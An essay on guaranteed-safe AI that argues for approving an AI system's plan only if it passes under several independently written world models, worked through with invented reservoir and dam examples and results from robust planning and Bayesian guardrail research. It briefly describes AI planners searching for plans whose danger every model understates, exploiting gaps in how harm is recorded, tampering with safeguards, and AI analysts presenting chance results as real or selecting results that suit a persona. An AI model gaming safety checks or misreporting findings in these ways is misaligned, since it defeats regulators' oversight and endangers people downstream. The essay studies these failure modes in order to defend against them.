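# Requiring a plan to pass under every one of several independently built world models

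## A safety proof depends on the world model it uses

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that require a mathematical guarantee for an AI system's plan before anyone carries it out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show its absence. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. They want AI systems in dangerous settings to meet the kind of standard that regulators already apply to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

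A safety proof relies on a world model that someone has to write. A writer who wants a plan approved can often get it approved by choosing convenient but individually defensible assumptions. One proposed safeguard is to have several parties write world models separately and to allow the plan only if it passes under every one. It is far from obvious that this works, or that enough good plans would pass to make it worthwhile.

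### What the proof covers

The framework has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an action affects the world. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often with a threshold for the maximum probability of harm. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether the plan meets the specification under the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how the framework could be used to screen DNA sequences that customers order. The world model links molecular structures to disease, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could be used in a pathogen, and the system must verify that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

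A specification can refer to harmful outcomes only if the verifier has a world model. Without one, the verifier can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a floodgate opens whenever a gauge reads above some level. Checking whether the town downstream stays dry requires a model of how rain, rivers and gates behave.

The guarantee is defined "with respect to the world model", so every result depends on that model. Suppose the threshold for the probability of harm is 0.01 a year and the verifier proves a probability of 0.005. This means that the plan would cause harm in about one year out of two hundred if the world behaved as the model describes. The proof would still be valid if the model left out earthquakes. How well the result applies to an actual river depends on how accurate the model is, which the proof does not test.

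Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a safety proof depends on its world model, and they calculate how model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 0.37. They also ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. Some critics think the world is too complicated for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

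That answer is correct but incomplete. Settling a dispute over an assumption takes evidence, and sometimes the evidence is consistent with several assumptions. Whether a plan is proved safe can then depend on which assumption the world model contains.

The definition allows a guarantee to use a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and legibly, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and making the verifier check the specification against each. Requiring a plan to pass under several world models extends this idea from human behaviour to the whole model.

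### World models written by AI systems

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus in AI research on what a world model is; the term covers both video generators and robot simulators. A safety proof needs a world model that a person can read and a verifier can compute with. Engineers have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists have done so for epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can model economies or ecosystems by hand, and they expect language models to take over part of the writing. The resulting world models would be probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers with stated probabilities, so that running one many times yields a spread of possible futures. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties. *The Singapore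 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities and describes them as still challenging to construct.

Work on writing world models has begun nonetheless. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the world model for a robot that searches a room for an apple. Given ten recorded demonstrations and a code template, the language model wrote four small programs that describe where things are at the start, how actions change them, what the robot will observe, and what earns a reward. A separate planning algorithm then used the programs to choose each move. In trials with a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, the program for the starting state put the apple on one class of furniture, as in the demonstrations, and the robot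 searched more efficiently than it did with a model that allowed the apple to be anywhere.

The researchers graded these programs by coverage, the share of recorded events to which a program gives any probability above zero. Programs that give an event a probability of one in a thousand or one in eighty get the same grade, though a safety threshold may lie between the two. The researchers also built models from the demonstrations alone, without corrections from the agent's later runs. In a simulated maze, an agent planning with such a model walked into lava because the model had no rule that lava kills.

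In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a planner's results can depend on the assumptions in its world model. Their planner runs a simulated coffee shop for 50 days, using a model that combines code from a language model with a graph of which quantities influence which. They tested three versions of the graph on the same shop. With a graph that the system found by searching the data under a language model's guidance, the shop finished with an average budget of 9,951. The average fell to 4,853, with wide variation between runs, when the researchers treated the quantities as independent, and to 988 when they used an arbitrary chain of influences.

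A world model described as "verified" in this literature may still get the true dynamics wrong. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program written by a language model if it runs without breaking rules declared in advance, and they state that this does not prove the program matches the true dynamics. When a small language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none reproduced the true rules in every branch. Such a check catches broken code, but not a model that runs within the declared rules and still understates floods.

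So far, researchers have used these models mostly for planning and training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AI-written code as an increasingly prominent form of world model. There is much less work on verification. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study that treats an agent's safety as a probability, and none that applies standard probabilistic checking tools to the plans of language-model agents. Because probabilistic safety proofs over AI-written world models are still largely a proposal, now is a good time to ask how someone could cheat on them.

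### Favourable assumption choice

In an invented example, an AI system proposes an operating plan for a reservoir that keeps the water high through the flood season to generate more electricity. Under the plan, the dam can handle inflows of up to 2,400 cubic metres per second. The plan meets the safety specification if the yearly chance of a larger inflow is at most 0.01. The electricity company seeking approval is the *sponsor*, and an engineer it employs is the *author* of the world model.

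The author has to describe how large the biggest inflow of a year can get. A common tool is the generalised extreme-value distribution, a family of curves for yearly maxima with three settings: a location (roughly, the size of an ordinary year's peak), a scale (how much the peaks vary) and a shape (how slowly the chance of ever larger floods dies away). For a shape ξ above zero, the chance that a year's peak exceeds x is

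1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(x − location)/scale]^(−1/ξ))

and for shape zero it is 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − location)/scale)). Suppose everyone accepts a location of 1,000 and a scale of 200, which puts 2,400 seven scale units above the location. With shape 0.2 the square bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4. Raised to the power −5 it gives 0.0126, and the yearly chance comes to about 0.0125. The same steps for other shapes give this:

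| Shape | Peak inflow with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a larger one (m³/s) | Same, 1 in 100 (m³/s) | Yearly chance above 2,400 m³/s | Verdict at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,450 | 1,920 | 0.0009 | passes |
| 0.1 | 1,505 | 2,168 | 0.005 | passes |
| 0.2 | 1,568 | 2,509 | 0.0125 | fails |

The verdict changes at a shape of about 0.17, and a short flood record may well not be enough to tell whether the river's shape is above or below that value. Suppose a 40-year record contains no inflow above 2,400. The chance of such a record is 96% under shape 0, 82% under shape 0.1 and 61% under shape 0.2, so it favours the mildest curve over the harshest by a factor of only 1.6. The smaller floods provide some information too, but the curves lie close together where most of the data fall, and refitting location and scale can remove part of the remaining difference.

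An author who chooses shape 0 has therefore not falsified anything. This is *favourable assumption choice*, which means picking, from the assumptions that the evidence permits, those that make the plan look safe. The plan passes with an elevenfold margin, and the verifier's proof contains no errors. To a regulator, the model looks the same as one written by an honest engineer who prefers shape 0 because it is simpler.

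*HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which modellers predicted widely different flows for the same river basin because they had made different modelling decisions. It also cites a finding that modellers often choose a model from prior experience rather than for its suitability. AI agents are starting to do this work too. *HydroAgent* (2026) reports a test of nine agents on calibrating a model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods.

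Fang and colleagues let an AI agent make the research decisions on four questions, including how to use a reservoir's releases to predict the flow downstream. With ordinary coding tools, 7 of the agent's 23 claims failed a recheck, 6 of them on the reservoir question. In every failure, the agent had presented a difference as real when random variation could explain it. The researchers then supplied modelling tools and made the agent write down its decisions and its standard of success before it saw the final results, and only 2 of 41 claims failed. The study covers a single language model, and the researchers built the software they were testing, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The failures are still a reason to be wary of agents that set their own assumptions, and they occurred without any pressure from a sponsor.

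In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the same data and hypothesis but different personas, which acted something like sponsors. The analysts reached sharply different conclusions through defensible choices, and the persona shifted how often they declared the hypothesis supported. Screening the analyses for compliance narrowed the spread but did not remove it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) traces how this happens. Agents assigned a prior belief tried various analyses and then selected results that suited the belief. Analyses that passed review still supported a wide range of answers, and only combinations of choices separated the positive results from the negative ones.

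These studies looked at data analysis and used personas rather than financial incentives, and a safety case might attract closer scrutiny. The point about combinations is still a problem for regulators. The reservoir example has one questionable number that is easy to see, but in a realistic model the leniency may be spread across thirty small choices, each of which passes inspection.

### Requiring every model to agree

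The proposed remedy replaces a single author's world model with a *panel* of models, which several authors build separately from the same evidence. The verifier checks the plan against each model. Under the *unanimity rule*, the regulator allows the plan only if it passes every check, so the most pessimistic verdict decides. With one model for each of the three shapes on the panel, the reservoir plan fails, and the company's engineer cannot change that by insisting on shape 0. If the regulator instead averaged the three probabilities, the mean would be about 0.006 and the plan would pass. The rule's guarantee about the actual river depends on at least one model being pessimistic enough.

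The engineer's freedom may pass to whoever picks the model builders. Flood specialists have known preferences, so a company could regain approval by recruiting three who favour shapes of 0.1 or less. Banks face a similar temptation when they build the models used to set their own capital requirements.

Building the models separately does not ensure that their mistakes differ, either. All three curves in the example belong to one family, and their authors would all fit them to the same record of ordinary floods. That record does not include the failure of another dam upstream. If such a failure is the real danger, the panel has a *shared blind spot*, a hazard that every model omits or understates, and the plan passes under all three. Similarly, ten language models working only from the demonstrations that Curtis and colleagues collected might all have left out the lava.

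The rule can reject safe plans even when every author is honest. A plan must pass under every author's model, so adding an author never makes passing easier. If floods on this river follow shape 0, the plan is eleven times safer than the specification requires, but a single author who chooses 0.2 would still block it. An author who chooses 0.3 would put the yearly chance at 0.023. With enough cautious authors, every plan for the reservoir might fail, including plans that are safer than the way its operators run it today.

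## What passing under every model guarantees

The unanimity rule is short enough to write on one line. Suppose the panel has k models, and model i gives a probability pᵢ that the plan causes harm. If the threshold is t, the regulator allows the plan when

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ) ≤ t

and rejects it otherwise. The reservoir plan fails because its largest probability, 0.0125, is above the threshold of 0.01. Sometimes a verifier cannot compute a harm probability exactly and proves an upper bound instead. The regulator can then use the bound in place of pᵢ, and the reasoning below still holds.

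### One sufficiently pessimistic model is enough

Let p* be the true probability that the plan causes harm. A model is *sufficient* for the plan if it does not understate p*. If the plan passes and some model j on the panel is sufficient, then

p* ≤ pⱼ ≤ max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ t

and the plan meets the threshold in reality. Only the first inequality is a claim about the world. The second is arithmetic, and the third is what passing means.

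A sufficient model need not be accurate, so the condition is weaker than it may look. If the river follows shape 0.1, the model with shape 0.2 is wrong in the safe direction. It could also be wrong about electricity prices, fish stocks and the speed of the gates, as long as its total for this plan is not too low.

The sufficient model can also differ from plan to plan. Suppose one engineer exaggerates floods and ignores landslides, while another worries about landslides and thinks floods are mild. The first engineer's model may be sufficient for a plan that keeps the reservoir full through the flood season, and the second's may be sufficient for a plan that lowers the water quickly, which can destabilise wet banks. Either plan would be safe enough if it passed under both models, even though neither model describes the reservoir well.

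*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about a committee of wise humans. All the members' theories fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm under any member's theory is then an upper bound on the true probability. The bound would also hold without a correct theory if at least one member's theory overstated the danger. Real committee members are not equally wise, so the paper then adjusts for how plausible each theory is.

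Nobody can be certain that a panel contains a sufficient model, but the probability that it does still limits the risk. If there is a 95% chance that the panel contains a sufficient model for a submitted plan, the chance that the plan is too dangerous and passes anyway is at most 5%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets a related result, which follows from the same argument, as an exercise. If a planner builds a set of models from random data and picks the plan with the best worst-case result over the set, the probability that the plan does at least that well is no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model.

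That 5% is a share of the plans submitted, not of the plans approved. Suppose a regulator receives 100 plans, the panel lacks a sufficient model for 5 of them, and only 20 pass. If all 5 are among the 20, a quarter of the approved plans would be too dangerous. An AI system that generates plans until one passes could raise that share further, because its search selects for plans whose danger every model understates.

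A small error in the models weakens the guarantee only slightly. If the most pessimistic model understates the true probability of harm by 0.002, a plan that passes at a threshold of 0.01 has a true harm probability of at most 0.012.

### Why averaging is easier to game

An extra model never makes it easier to pass, so a sponsor gains nothing by recruiting a lenient author to join an existing panel. The sponsor can gain from this if the regulator instead takes the mean or median of the models' probabilities. The table applies all three rules to the reservoir plan and includes a panel whose authors chose shapes of 0.2 and 0.3.

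| Shapes on the panel | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.006, passes | 0.005, passes | 0.0125, fails |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.018, fails | 0.018, fails | 0.023, fails |
| 0.2, 0.3 and two authors who choose 0 | 0.009, passes | 0.007, passes | 0.023, fails |

In the last row, the company has added two engineers who prefer the mildest curve. Adding them changes the verdict under the mean and the median, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river.

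There is a reasonable case for the mean. A regulator who thinks shapes 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely should put the yearly chance of an excessive inflow at 0.006, and may find it odd to reject a plan she considers safe enough. But equal weights are an assumption, and the evidence may permit many others. A company could argue for weights that favour shape 0, just as its engineer argued for shape 0. The unanimity rule avoids that argument. A weighted average can never exceed the largest probability, and equals it when all the weight is on that model. A plan therefore passes under the unanimity rule exactly when its weighted average passes for every choice of weights.

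The mean also dilutes warnings on a large panel. Suppose 99 models give a plan no chance of causing harm and one gives it a 90% chance. The mean is 0.9%, and the plan passes. The median is worse, since 49 models out of 100 could predict certain harm without affecting it. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about letting committee members vote with equal weights, because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. Rules that let a plan pass when it fails under one or two models partly share this weakness.

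The mean and the maximum lead to different results only because the specification allows some risk. If the threshold were zero, the results would be the same, since an average of probabilities is zero only if each of them is zero.

### The worst model and the worst of each part

The unanimity rule tests the plan under each model as a whole. A regulator could instead go through the plan step by step and use the most pessimistic figure that any model gives for each step. This rule is stricter and can reject a plan that passes under every model.

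Imagine a plan with two steps. The operators first lower the lake through an outlet tunnel and then refill it against the embankment. Instruments show a leak somewhere, and the engineers disagree about where the weak spot is. Engineer A thinks it is in the embankment, so model A gives the first step a 1% chance of failure and the second 9%. Engineer B thinks it is in the tunnel, so model B has the figures the other way round. The chance that at least one step fails is the same under both models:

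1 − 0.99 × 0.91 = 0.099, or about 9.9%

With a threshold of 10%, the plan passes. Taking the worst figure for each step gives

1 − 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.172, or about 17.2%

and the plan fails. The second calculation describes a dam with two weak spots, which neither engineer believes in.

The gap widens with the number of steps. With ten steps and ten models, each of which gives a different step a 9% chance of failure and the other nine steps 1%, the plan's total chance of failure is about 17% under every model. Using the highest estimate for each step raises the total to about 61%.

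People combine worst parts mainly because it makes the calculation easier. Much of the research on this subject uses Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the current state and the chosen action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the decision-maker judges each plan by its worst result over a set of possible transition probabilities. The set is *rectangular* if taking the probabilities for some states from one member and those for the remaining states from another always produces a member of the set. A planner can then work out the worst case one state at a time. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, without special assumptions about the rewards, this method works only for rectangular sets.

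A panel of separately written models is usually not rectangular. To use the standard method, an analyst has to enlarge the panel to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which adds all the mixtures. A regulator who uses an ordinary robust-planning tool on the panel may therefore apply the stricter rule without noticing. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, make a related criticism of methods that treat the uncertainty at each step as independent. Such methods ignore what the decision-maker learns as events unfold, so their results tend to be too pessimistic. In the dam example, signs of strain in the tunnel during the first step would be evidence for model B, under which the second step is fairly safe.

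Checking a plan against each whole model separately can miss a danger that combines hazards different authors noticed. Suppose the engineer who models only floods and the one who models only landslides each give the reservoir plan a 0.008 yearly chance of harm, and each is right about the hazard they model. The plan passes under both models at a threshold of 0.01, but if the two hazards are independent, the true chance of harm is about 0.016. Neither model is sufficient, although together they cover everything that could go wrong. A stricter check that combines the worst parts of each model would have rejected the plan. The stricter check makes sense when hazards can occur together, as floods and landslides can after a long storm, while the whole-model check is acceptable when the authors offer competing explanations of the same evidence.

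### Translating the models into one specification

Comparing p₁ with p₂ makes sense only if both are probabilities of the same event. Authors who work separately are unlikely to use the same variables. One might model the river's flow hour by hour, another the daily level of the lake, and a third the movement of soil in the banks. Before the verifier can check a plan, someone has to decide which outcomes in each model count as harm under the common safety specification. Each pᵢ therefore depends on that decision as well as on the model, and it can leave out a hazard that the model includes.

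The reservoir specification refers to inflows above 2,400 cubic metres per second. Suppose the landslide engineer's model includes a 0.015 yearly chance that a slope collapses into the lake and pushes a wave over the dam. Inflow does not exceed 2,400 in this event, so a literal translation of the specification classes it as harmless, and the model might contribute a probability of 0.001 to the panel. The plan then passes under the engineer's model, even though the engineer expected a disaster more often than the threshold allows.

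Differences in scale have a similar effect. A flood may peak at 2,600 for three hours while the daily average is only 1,900. If the translation compares the daily average with the limit, it records no harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. They note that a more abstract description can make some specifications easier to state and verify, but may be less accurate. Their more demanding kinds of world model must be a *sound abstraction*, which roughly means that the simplified model must allow for everything that can happen in the detailed one. A river model that keeps only daily averages fails this condition if it cannot represent a short peak. Proving soundness for every model on a panel would take a lot of work, but the condition is a useful guide to what a translation should preserve.

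An AI system that writes plans could make translation errors more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues separate the prediction of what happens from the judgement of whether it is harmful. In a simple case, the probability of harm from an action is the sum, over all possible next states, of the probability of each state times the probability that it is harmful. They note that this separation helps in studying how an agent might tamper with its safeguards. If the harm record is reliable except in a few states that are difficult to reach, the agent can try to reach those states, where harm occurs but goes unrecorded. A planner rewarded for plans that pass has a similar incentive. If the translation counts floods but not landslides, the planner may favour rapid changes in the water level, which reduce flood risk but increase landslide risk.

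The choice of translator matters for the same reason as the choice of author. If one office translates every model, a single mistake can affect the whole panel, and adding more models does not help. If each author translates their own model, a lenient translation can weaken only that model. The regulator can also count any outcome without a clear counterpart in the specification as harm until someone shows otherwise. This produces more false alarms, but it lets people openly dispute omissions that would otherwise go unnoticed. It would also help to specify the outcome people care about, such as water going over the dam, instead of one of its causes.

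### Checking a plan and finding one

Once the translations are in place, checking a finished plan is simple. The verifier runs once for each model, so a panel of ten takes about ten times as much computation as a single model of similar size. The runs can happen in parallel, and a single failure is enough to reject the plan. Sometimes this check is all that is needed. Grand-Clément and colleagues mention researchers who wanted to know the worst-case cost of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening and did not need to design a new one.

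Checking a plan takes little computation only because the panel is a short list. If a regulator replaced the list with an infinite set of models that satisfy certain constraints, finding the worst case for even one fixed plan could be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a manageable time as they grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finding a plan that passes under every model is much harder than checking one. To study this problem, Raskin and Sankur introduced the multiple-environment Markov decision process, a set of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The decision-maker must choose one strategy without knowing which environment is real. Their example is a medical treatment that must work for two populations of patients when doctors cannot tell which population a patient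 belongs to.

With a single environment, a computer can find in polynomial time the best strategy for reaching a goal, and that strategy needs no randomness or memory of past events. Raskin and Sankur show that with two environments, deciding whether some strategy reaches the goal with a given probability in both is NP-hard, even when the system can never return to a state it has left. They also show that the best strategy may have to make random choices and remember an unlimited number of past events.

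Memory helps because it lets a player learn which environment she is in. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 52-card deck that has one card missing. The player can look at the top card and shuffle it back in as often as she likes before guessing which card is missing. Each possible missing card is a separate environment. No guess made at the start would be right in all 52, but a player who waits until she has seen 51 different cards wins with probability 1 in every environment. If the deck instead has an extra copy of one card, she can draw many times and name the card she has seen most often. With enough draws, her chance of winning gets as close to 1 as she likes but never reaches it.

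A sponsor could use the same idea to win a cautious panel's approval. The electricity company might submit a plan that starts with a low water level and raises it only if the floods are mild. But observing a river provides much less information than observing cards. The 40-year record in the earlier example barely distinguished the three curves, so an adaptive plan might have to keep the water low for decades.

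Chatterjee and colleagues later studied whether strategies can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment. They show that this can be decided in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. If the number can grow, the problem is as hard as any that can be solved with polynomial memory, and known methods may take exponential time. It is harder still to decide whether a strategy can meet a safety threshold such as 0.99 in every environment. Their algorithm answers that question approximately, using memory that can grow doubly exponentially.

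Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, reduce the memory to a single exponential, or to a polynomial if the probabilities in the input are written in a longer format. Their algorithm gives each environment a starting weight and updates the weights as the system moves. When an environment's weight falls close to zero, the algorithm drops it and continues until only an ordinary Markov decision process remains. To cover every environment, it repeats the calculation for many different starting weights. These are worst-case limits, and particular problems may be much easier. The results also assume that all the environments share the same states, so separately written models would first have to be translated into a common set of states.

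This division of work suits safety approval because the sponsor has to find the plan, by any method it likes, including guesswork by an AI system, and the regulator only has to check it. However, a sponsor's failure to find a passing plan is weak evidence that none exists, so some of the drawbacks of requiring unanimity may come from the difficulty of the search.

A random choice between two plans can pass even when each plan fails by itself. Suppose plan X has a harm probability of 0.001 under model A and 0.018 under model B, and plan Y has the same figures reversed. Both plans fail at a threshold of 0.01. If the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the probability of harm is 0.0095 under each model, so the coin toss passes. The guarantee is still valid, because the true probability of harm before the toss is at most 0.0095 if either model is correct. After the toss, though,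 the operator carries out a plan that the regulator would have rejected. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised decisions are hard to explain to practitioners. A regulator who objects to this can require each plan the coin might select to pass separately.

Bordais and Raskin also prove a result that helps to explain refusals. The best success probability that any strategy can guarantee in every environment equals the best average success probability under the least favourable weighting of the environments. Suppose a deck contains either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse, and a player must guess which after seeing one card. If she guesses that the deck has two copies of the card she saw, she wins with probability 2/3 in both cases. The best average with equal weights is also 2/3, so equal weights are the least favourable here. For a panel, the theorem implies that if every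 possible plan, including randomised ones, falls short of the threshold under at least one model, then some single weighting of the models makes every plan fall short on average. The regulator could show the sponsor that weighting and ask which part of it is unreasonable.

### Older theories that use the worst case

Judging an option by its worst result over several probability models is an established idea in finance and economics. In finance, it appears in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposes four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk. A position that loses at least as much as another in every outcome must count as at least as risky. Adding cash to a position must reduce its risk by the amount added, and doubling a position must double its risk. The fourth condition, *subadditivity*, is that the risk of two positions combined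 must never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

*Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* explains that a coherent risk measure equals the maximum expected loss under several probability measures. The unanimity rule fits this description. If harm counts as a loss of 1 and no harm as 0, the expected loss under model i is the probability of harm, pᵢ, and the panel's figure is the largest pᵢ.

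Subadditivity also explains the gap in the dam example, because the largest expected loss for a whole plan can never exceed the sum of the largest expected losses for its steps. Under each model, the expected number of failed steps is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the largest expected loss for the whole plan is 0.10. The largest expected losses for the separate steps add up to 0.18.

The median of several models does not satisfy this condition. Suppose one hazard causes an expected loss of 0.03 under the first of three models and none under the other two, while another hazard causes 0.03 under the second model only. The median for each hazard is zero. Together they cause an expected loss of 0.03 under two of the three models, so the median is 0.03. A regulator who approved the hazards separately would have estimated their combined risk as zero. Artzner and colleagues found that quantile-based measures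 of financial risk can also violate subadditivity, and suggested a way to repair them. The median is also a quantile, here taken across models instead of losses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) presents the corresponding theory in economics. It describes a decision-maker who cannot settle on one probability distribution and keeps a set of them. She values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the highest such value. If harm has a utility of −1 and no harm has a utility of 0, a plan's expected utility under model i is −pᵢ, and its lowest expected utility over the panel is −max(p₁, …, pₖ). The plan passes when this is at least −t.

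The unanimity rule uses only part of this theory. A maxmin decision-maker would choose the plan with the smallest worst-case probability of harm, whereas the rule only separates allowed plans from forbidden ones. The company can still pick the allowed plan that generates the most electricity. The theory also allows for cases like the coin toss, since a maxmin decision-maker can prefer a random mixture of two options to either alone.

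Gilboa and Schmeidler show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she had a set of distributions in mind. That set represents her own attitude to uncertainty. A panel, however, contains whatever models its builders happened to write, so the theory gives no reason to expect that one of those models is sufficient.

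## Limiting the panel to models the data support

A panel guarantees safety if it contains one sufficient model, but no plan would pass if a regulator tried to ensure this by adding every model anyone can think of. Whatever the electricity company proposes, somebody can write a model in which the dam has a hidden crack that opens the first time the operators follow the proposal. The 40-year record fits this model exactly as well as it fits the same model without the crack, because nobody has tried the plan yet. Even a plan to carry on as before fails under a model in which the crack opens next January.

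The regulator therefore needs a filter to determine which models count. The filter has to keep a sufficient model while removing enough others that some plans can pass. The sponsor can also game this filter, because a plan that fails under only one model will pass if that model is removed.

### Ranking theories by their posterior probability

Bengio and colleagues, who described the committee of wise humans, turn that idea into a filter. They call a world model a *theory* and give each theory a *prior*, its probability before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule gives the theory's *posterior* by multiplying the prior by the probability the theory assigned to the observations, then rescaling so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

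In the reservoir example, suppose each of the three shapes starts with a prior of one third. After 40 years without an inflow above 2,400, the posteriors are about 0.40 for shape 0, 0.34 for shape 0.1 and 0.26 for shape 0.2.

The filter ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps a running total. A theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes the theory itself. Here is how this works with four theories:

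| Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | stays | stays |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | stays | stays |
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 | drops out | stays |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | drops out | drops out |

The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list, which amounts to applying the unanimity rule to a filtered panel. At α = 1 the list contains only the top theory, and it grows as α falls. All three river shapes are still on the list at α = 0.1, so the reservoir plan still fails.

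### Why the true theory tends to stay on the list

The main result is that if α is less than δ × p, where p is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every moment, however long the data keep coming. As long as it is on the list, the highest probability of harm given by any listed theory is at least the true probability. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and the regulator accepts a 5% chance that it is ever missing from the list, any α below 0.01 is small enough.

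A coin example shows why this works. Suppose the coin is fair, but a rival theory puts the chance of heads at 80%. Each head multiplies the odds of the rival against the true theory by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. The same calculation works for other kinds of observation and any number of rivals, so 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory does not grow on average.

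A quantity that is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that is not expected to rise. If the chance were any higher, a trader could make money on average by buying the share and waiting. So the posterior of the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior. The running total cannot exceed 1, so a theory with a posterior of at least α always stays on the list.

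This argument does not require independent observations, so it can apply when an agent's past results influence what it does and sees next. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove the stronger result that the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 and that, after enough data, the regulator can rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. The proof does not show how much data is enough, so a regulator would not know when to rely on that theory.

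Data cannot separate some theories from the truth. For example, one theory might predict when the dam leaks and another when the leak sensor reports a leak. While the sensor works, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. With a small enough α, both stay on the list, and the guardrail uses whichever predicts more harm. This is an advantage of taking the worst case. But the hidden-crack theory stays on the list for the same reason, and the regulator could not tell from any record of past operations which of these warnings to take seriously.

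### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a *bandit* problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent can see them. A hidden vector determines which features count. An arm pays an average of one unit for each feature that is on and counts, with random noise added. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit close to the average payout of the best arm, so the arms that pay the most are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

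Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a theory, and the agent starts with the same prior for all of them. The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which forbids an arm if its estimate of the explosion risk exceeds a threshold. The first uses the true theory, which no real regulator would have. The second averages over the posterior, and the third uses the highest probability on the α list. The fourth uses the single cautious theory from the result for independent data, although the data here are not independent. If a guardrail forbids all ten arms, the episode ends.

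The researchers ran 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the list was long and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that averages, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Using the single cautious theory was about as restrictive as using a small α.

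Even the guardrail with the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1. If each step had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps would be about 93%. To keep that chance below 1%, the threshold for each step would have to be about 0.0004. This is a reason to check a plan's total risk instead of approving its steps one at a time.

The researchers also checked how often the highest probability on the list was at least as high as the true one. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at those values, the estimates for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5 were usually too low. The overestimates came from safer arms, where they are less useful.

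The theorem's condition is hard to meet in this game. With equal priors, the true theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so keeping the chance of failure to 5% requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 theories then start on the list, and each one stays until the data cut its posterior to less than a twentieth of its prior. For any α above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. At α = 0.1, the list for the first step contains ten theories, and since all 1,024 are tied, the choice of ten is arbitrary.

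This problem is worse for realistic models. A reservoir model with thirty unsettled yes-or-no assumptions has about a billion versions, and with equal priors α would have to be below 0.00000000005. Working through a billion detailed simulations would also be harder for a computer than working through 1,024 slot machines. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors. They say it is still an open problem how to correct for errors in those estimates, including loopholes that a planning agent might learn to exploit.

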